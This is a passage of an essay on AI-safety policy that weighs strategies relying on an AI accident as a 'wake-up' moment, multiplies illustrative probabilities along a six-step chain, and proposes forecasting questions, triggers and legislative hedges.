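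Some campaigners object to wake-up strategies on moral grounds. Elmore calls it callous to hope for a disaster that would make the work easier, since the purpose of the work is to prevent disasters. One reply is that people can hope for moments of attention instead, whatever causes them. That improves the tone but leaves a practical problem. A group whose plan depends on an accident gains from one, so it may start to neglect small repairs, or oppose a modest law because it would calm people down. Earthquake planners don't have this temptation because they cannot affect the earthquake. A good check is whether the group would prevent a minor AI accident if it could, knowing that this might make a new law less likely, because a group that would not has stopped working for safety.

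Demonstrations avoid most of this problem because nobody has to suffer. But they still carry some risk, since the Hugging Face breach began as a test of what models could do.

### Six steps, multiplied

Eli Lifland, who also later co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered Soares by multiplying four estimates. Lifland gave a 75 percent chance that there would be a warning shot, 50 percent that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, 35 percent that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5 percent that the plan would make the difference between disaster and a good future. The product was 0.66 percent, which Lifland considered high for a single way of reducing such a large risk.

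Lifland's steps focus on the planners, while the version below follows the event and the response to it. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

1. The event comes in time: 0.7
2. People who could act notice it: 0.8
3. They understand what it reveals: 0.6
4. They act: 0.6
5. The action is useful: 0.5
6. It lasts: 0.6

The product is about 0.06, or 6 percent. If preparation raises the chance of useful action from 0.5 to 0.8, the product rises to about 10 percent. The table shows the product for other inputs.

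| Assumptions | In time | Noticed | Understood | Action | Useful | Lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Preparation improves the content | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Preparation also makes action likelier and more durable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Useful shocks rarely come in time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2% |
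| Every step is likely | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26% |
| Every step is very likely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |

Effort raises the overall probability most when it goes into the weakest step. Raising "useful" from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the overall probability by a fifth, while raising "noticed" from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth.

Some failures are worse than others, which the total does not show. With the starting inputs, governments act in time about 20 percent of the time, and half of those actions are not useful. If half of the useless actions do real harm, for example by speeding up a race, the plan ends in harm about 5 percent of the time, almost as often as it succeeds. Preparation that raises the "useful" input from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the chance of harm to about 2 percent. A planner might value that reduction as much as the higher chance of success.

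The model also allows for only one shock. Once a timely event has happened, the probabilities of the other five steps multiply to about 8.6 percent, so five such events with independent outcomes give about a 36 percent chance of at least one success. An obstacle common to all of them, such as fear of China, lowers that chance. If the obstacle had an 80 percent chance of defeating every attempt, and each event otherwise had a 43 percent chance of success, the average chance per event would still be 8.6 percent. But the chance of at least one success in five would fall to about 19 percent. A planner may then gain more by removing the obstacle than by waiting for another event.

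Long chains like this tend to give estimates that are too low, because people often forget that each step assumes success at the earlier ones, and they leave out other routes to the same goal. An official who has already understood an event, for instance, is much more likely to act on it than an official picked at random. Governments sometimes act without a shock, as the United States did when it first limited CFCs. The chain is more useful for finding the weak step in a plan than for estimating how likely AI is to go well.

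### The steps against the cases

The breach came from models far short of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares expected of any survivable accident, and as far as anyone knows, it came in time to act on. How much time is enough depends on the response. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in three days, while the laws that followed major Swiss floods took four to nine years. A planner whose law needs five years should use a figure much lower than 0.7.

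A large event can still get little notice, as GPT-3 and the attacks on Mexican government agencies showed. For an accident that kills many people, a 0.8 chance of being noticed is probably too low an estimate.

People can agree on every fact about an event and still draw different lessons from it, which weakens strategies that count on a wake-up moment. An expert panel organised by SANS, which trains computer-security staff, could not agree on how much the Hugging Face breach changed, although it did conclude that nothing in the attack was new. People can likewise read a near miss as evidence either that disaster was close or that the safeguards held.

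Some sceptics may be almost impossible to persuade. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent, and expected to raise it to only 0.25 percent after a series of AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Perhaps they too were relying on a wake-up moment, and assumed that such accidents would frighten governments into preventing anything worse.

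The American government has acted after most of the recent shocks, so 0.6 for action may be too low if any action counts, but it may be far too high if only a law does.

The cases are most discouraging on whether the response is useful. South Korea and China responded to AlphaGo by funding AI, Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings, and the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a repeat of the breach that helped launch it. A figure of 0.5 for usefulness is generous for a group that wants limits on AI and has prepared nothing.

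Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, while the 1962 drug law is still in force. It is hard to make a policy both quick (the fourth step) and lasting (the sixth), because a president can act within days but a successor can undo the action just as fast. One way around this is to treat the quick order as temporary and have a bill ready that would make it permanent.

### Turning the plan into forecasts

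A planner can write each step as a question a stranger could answer later. The questions below are for someone who wants independent testing of AI models in the United States. Each forecast after the first assumes the answer to every earlier question was yes, and the percentages are again only examples.

| Step | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| In time | By the end of 2028, will an AI system, behaving in a way its operator did not intend, cause at least ten deaths or $500 million in damage? | 35% |
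| Noticed | Within 30 days, will a national poll find that at least 70% of American adults have heard of it? | 90% |
| Understood | Within six months, will an official investigation name the system's behaviour as a main cause? | 60% |
| Action | Within 12 months, will Congress or a federal agency adopt a binding rule for AI developers that cites the event? | 45% |
| Useful | Will the rule require outside testing of the most capable models before release? | 35% |
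| Lasts | Will that requirement still be in force three years later? | 65% |

The product is about 2 percent, which is a reason to look for a second route to independent testing but not necessarily to give up on this one. The planner should also forecast the opposite reaction, for example whether the government will announce at least $10 billion in new spending on AI development within a year of the accident. Both reactions could happen. The planner should ask about orders and requests separately, a lesson from the LEAP panel's question about restricted releases.

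Vague wording can make a forecasting question hard to resolve. A commenter on Soares's post mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers start taking the risk more seriously by 2028. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the technology employees' open letter of July 2026 counts, because the question includes no measure of seriousness and no test for whether an event caused the change. A better version would set a threshold in a named survey of researchers.

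The last question in the table might not have an answer until the end of 2032, and most of the others lapse if no accident happens, so the planner also needs some forecasts that resolve soon. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. A planner who believes that members of Congress are now alarmed could forecast whether they will. Another good question is whether all six companies in the White House Accord will hire an outside auditor by the end of December. A planner who gets several of these short-term forecasts wrong in the same direction should adjust the longer ones too.

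### Triggers and hedges

A forecast helps only if it changes what somebody does, so a planner should decide in advance what action each result will trigger. Grace makes this point about building alarms, and doing so also provides the schedule Yudkowsky asks for. Each trigger needs an observable event, an action, a deadline and a person responsible. Dario Amodei has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Without a stated threshold, nobody can tell whether the evidence is strong enough, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that it isn't.

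For a group that is saving money for a crisis, the most important trigger is a date. The group might decide to spend half its reserve by the end of 2027 if no accident has met its definition of a crisis by then, because waiting stops making sense if the crisis is likely to come too late. Another trigger could be an accident that officials notice but misread, after which named experts would publish a short account within 48 hours of what is known about the cause and what would change their minds. The group should also have a rule for false alarms, such as a promise to withdraw a warning publicly if an investigation finds that AI played little part.

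The main danger to hedge against is a race. A campaign that stresses foreign threats may win attention faster, but it makes a race more likely. Some measures are worth having whether a government slows down or speeds up, including better protection against model theft, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and a tested way to shut systems down. A planner can put these first and save stricter limits until they have support. It would help to have a version of those limits that takes effect only when other countries accept similar ones, since the objection most likely to defeat them is the fear of being the only country to stop.

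A badly aimed law is easier to guard against, because much of the work is checking. Before an accident, drafters can check what their text would have required in each of a list of past incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would have done poorly on this test in July 2026, and a few added definitions might fix it. Drafters should also check whether the text would stop harmless work that makes people safer, such as a security team using a model to find flaws in its own software. They could also require a review after two years, much as the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to revisit their limits. A review is usually better than an expiry date, which would force supporters to win the same vote again after public attention had faded.
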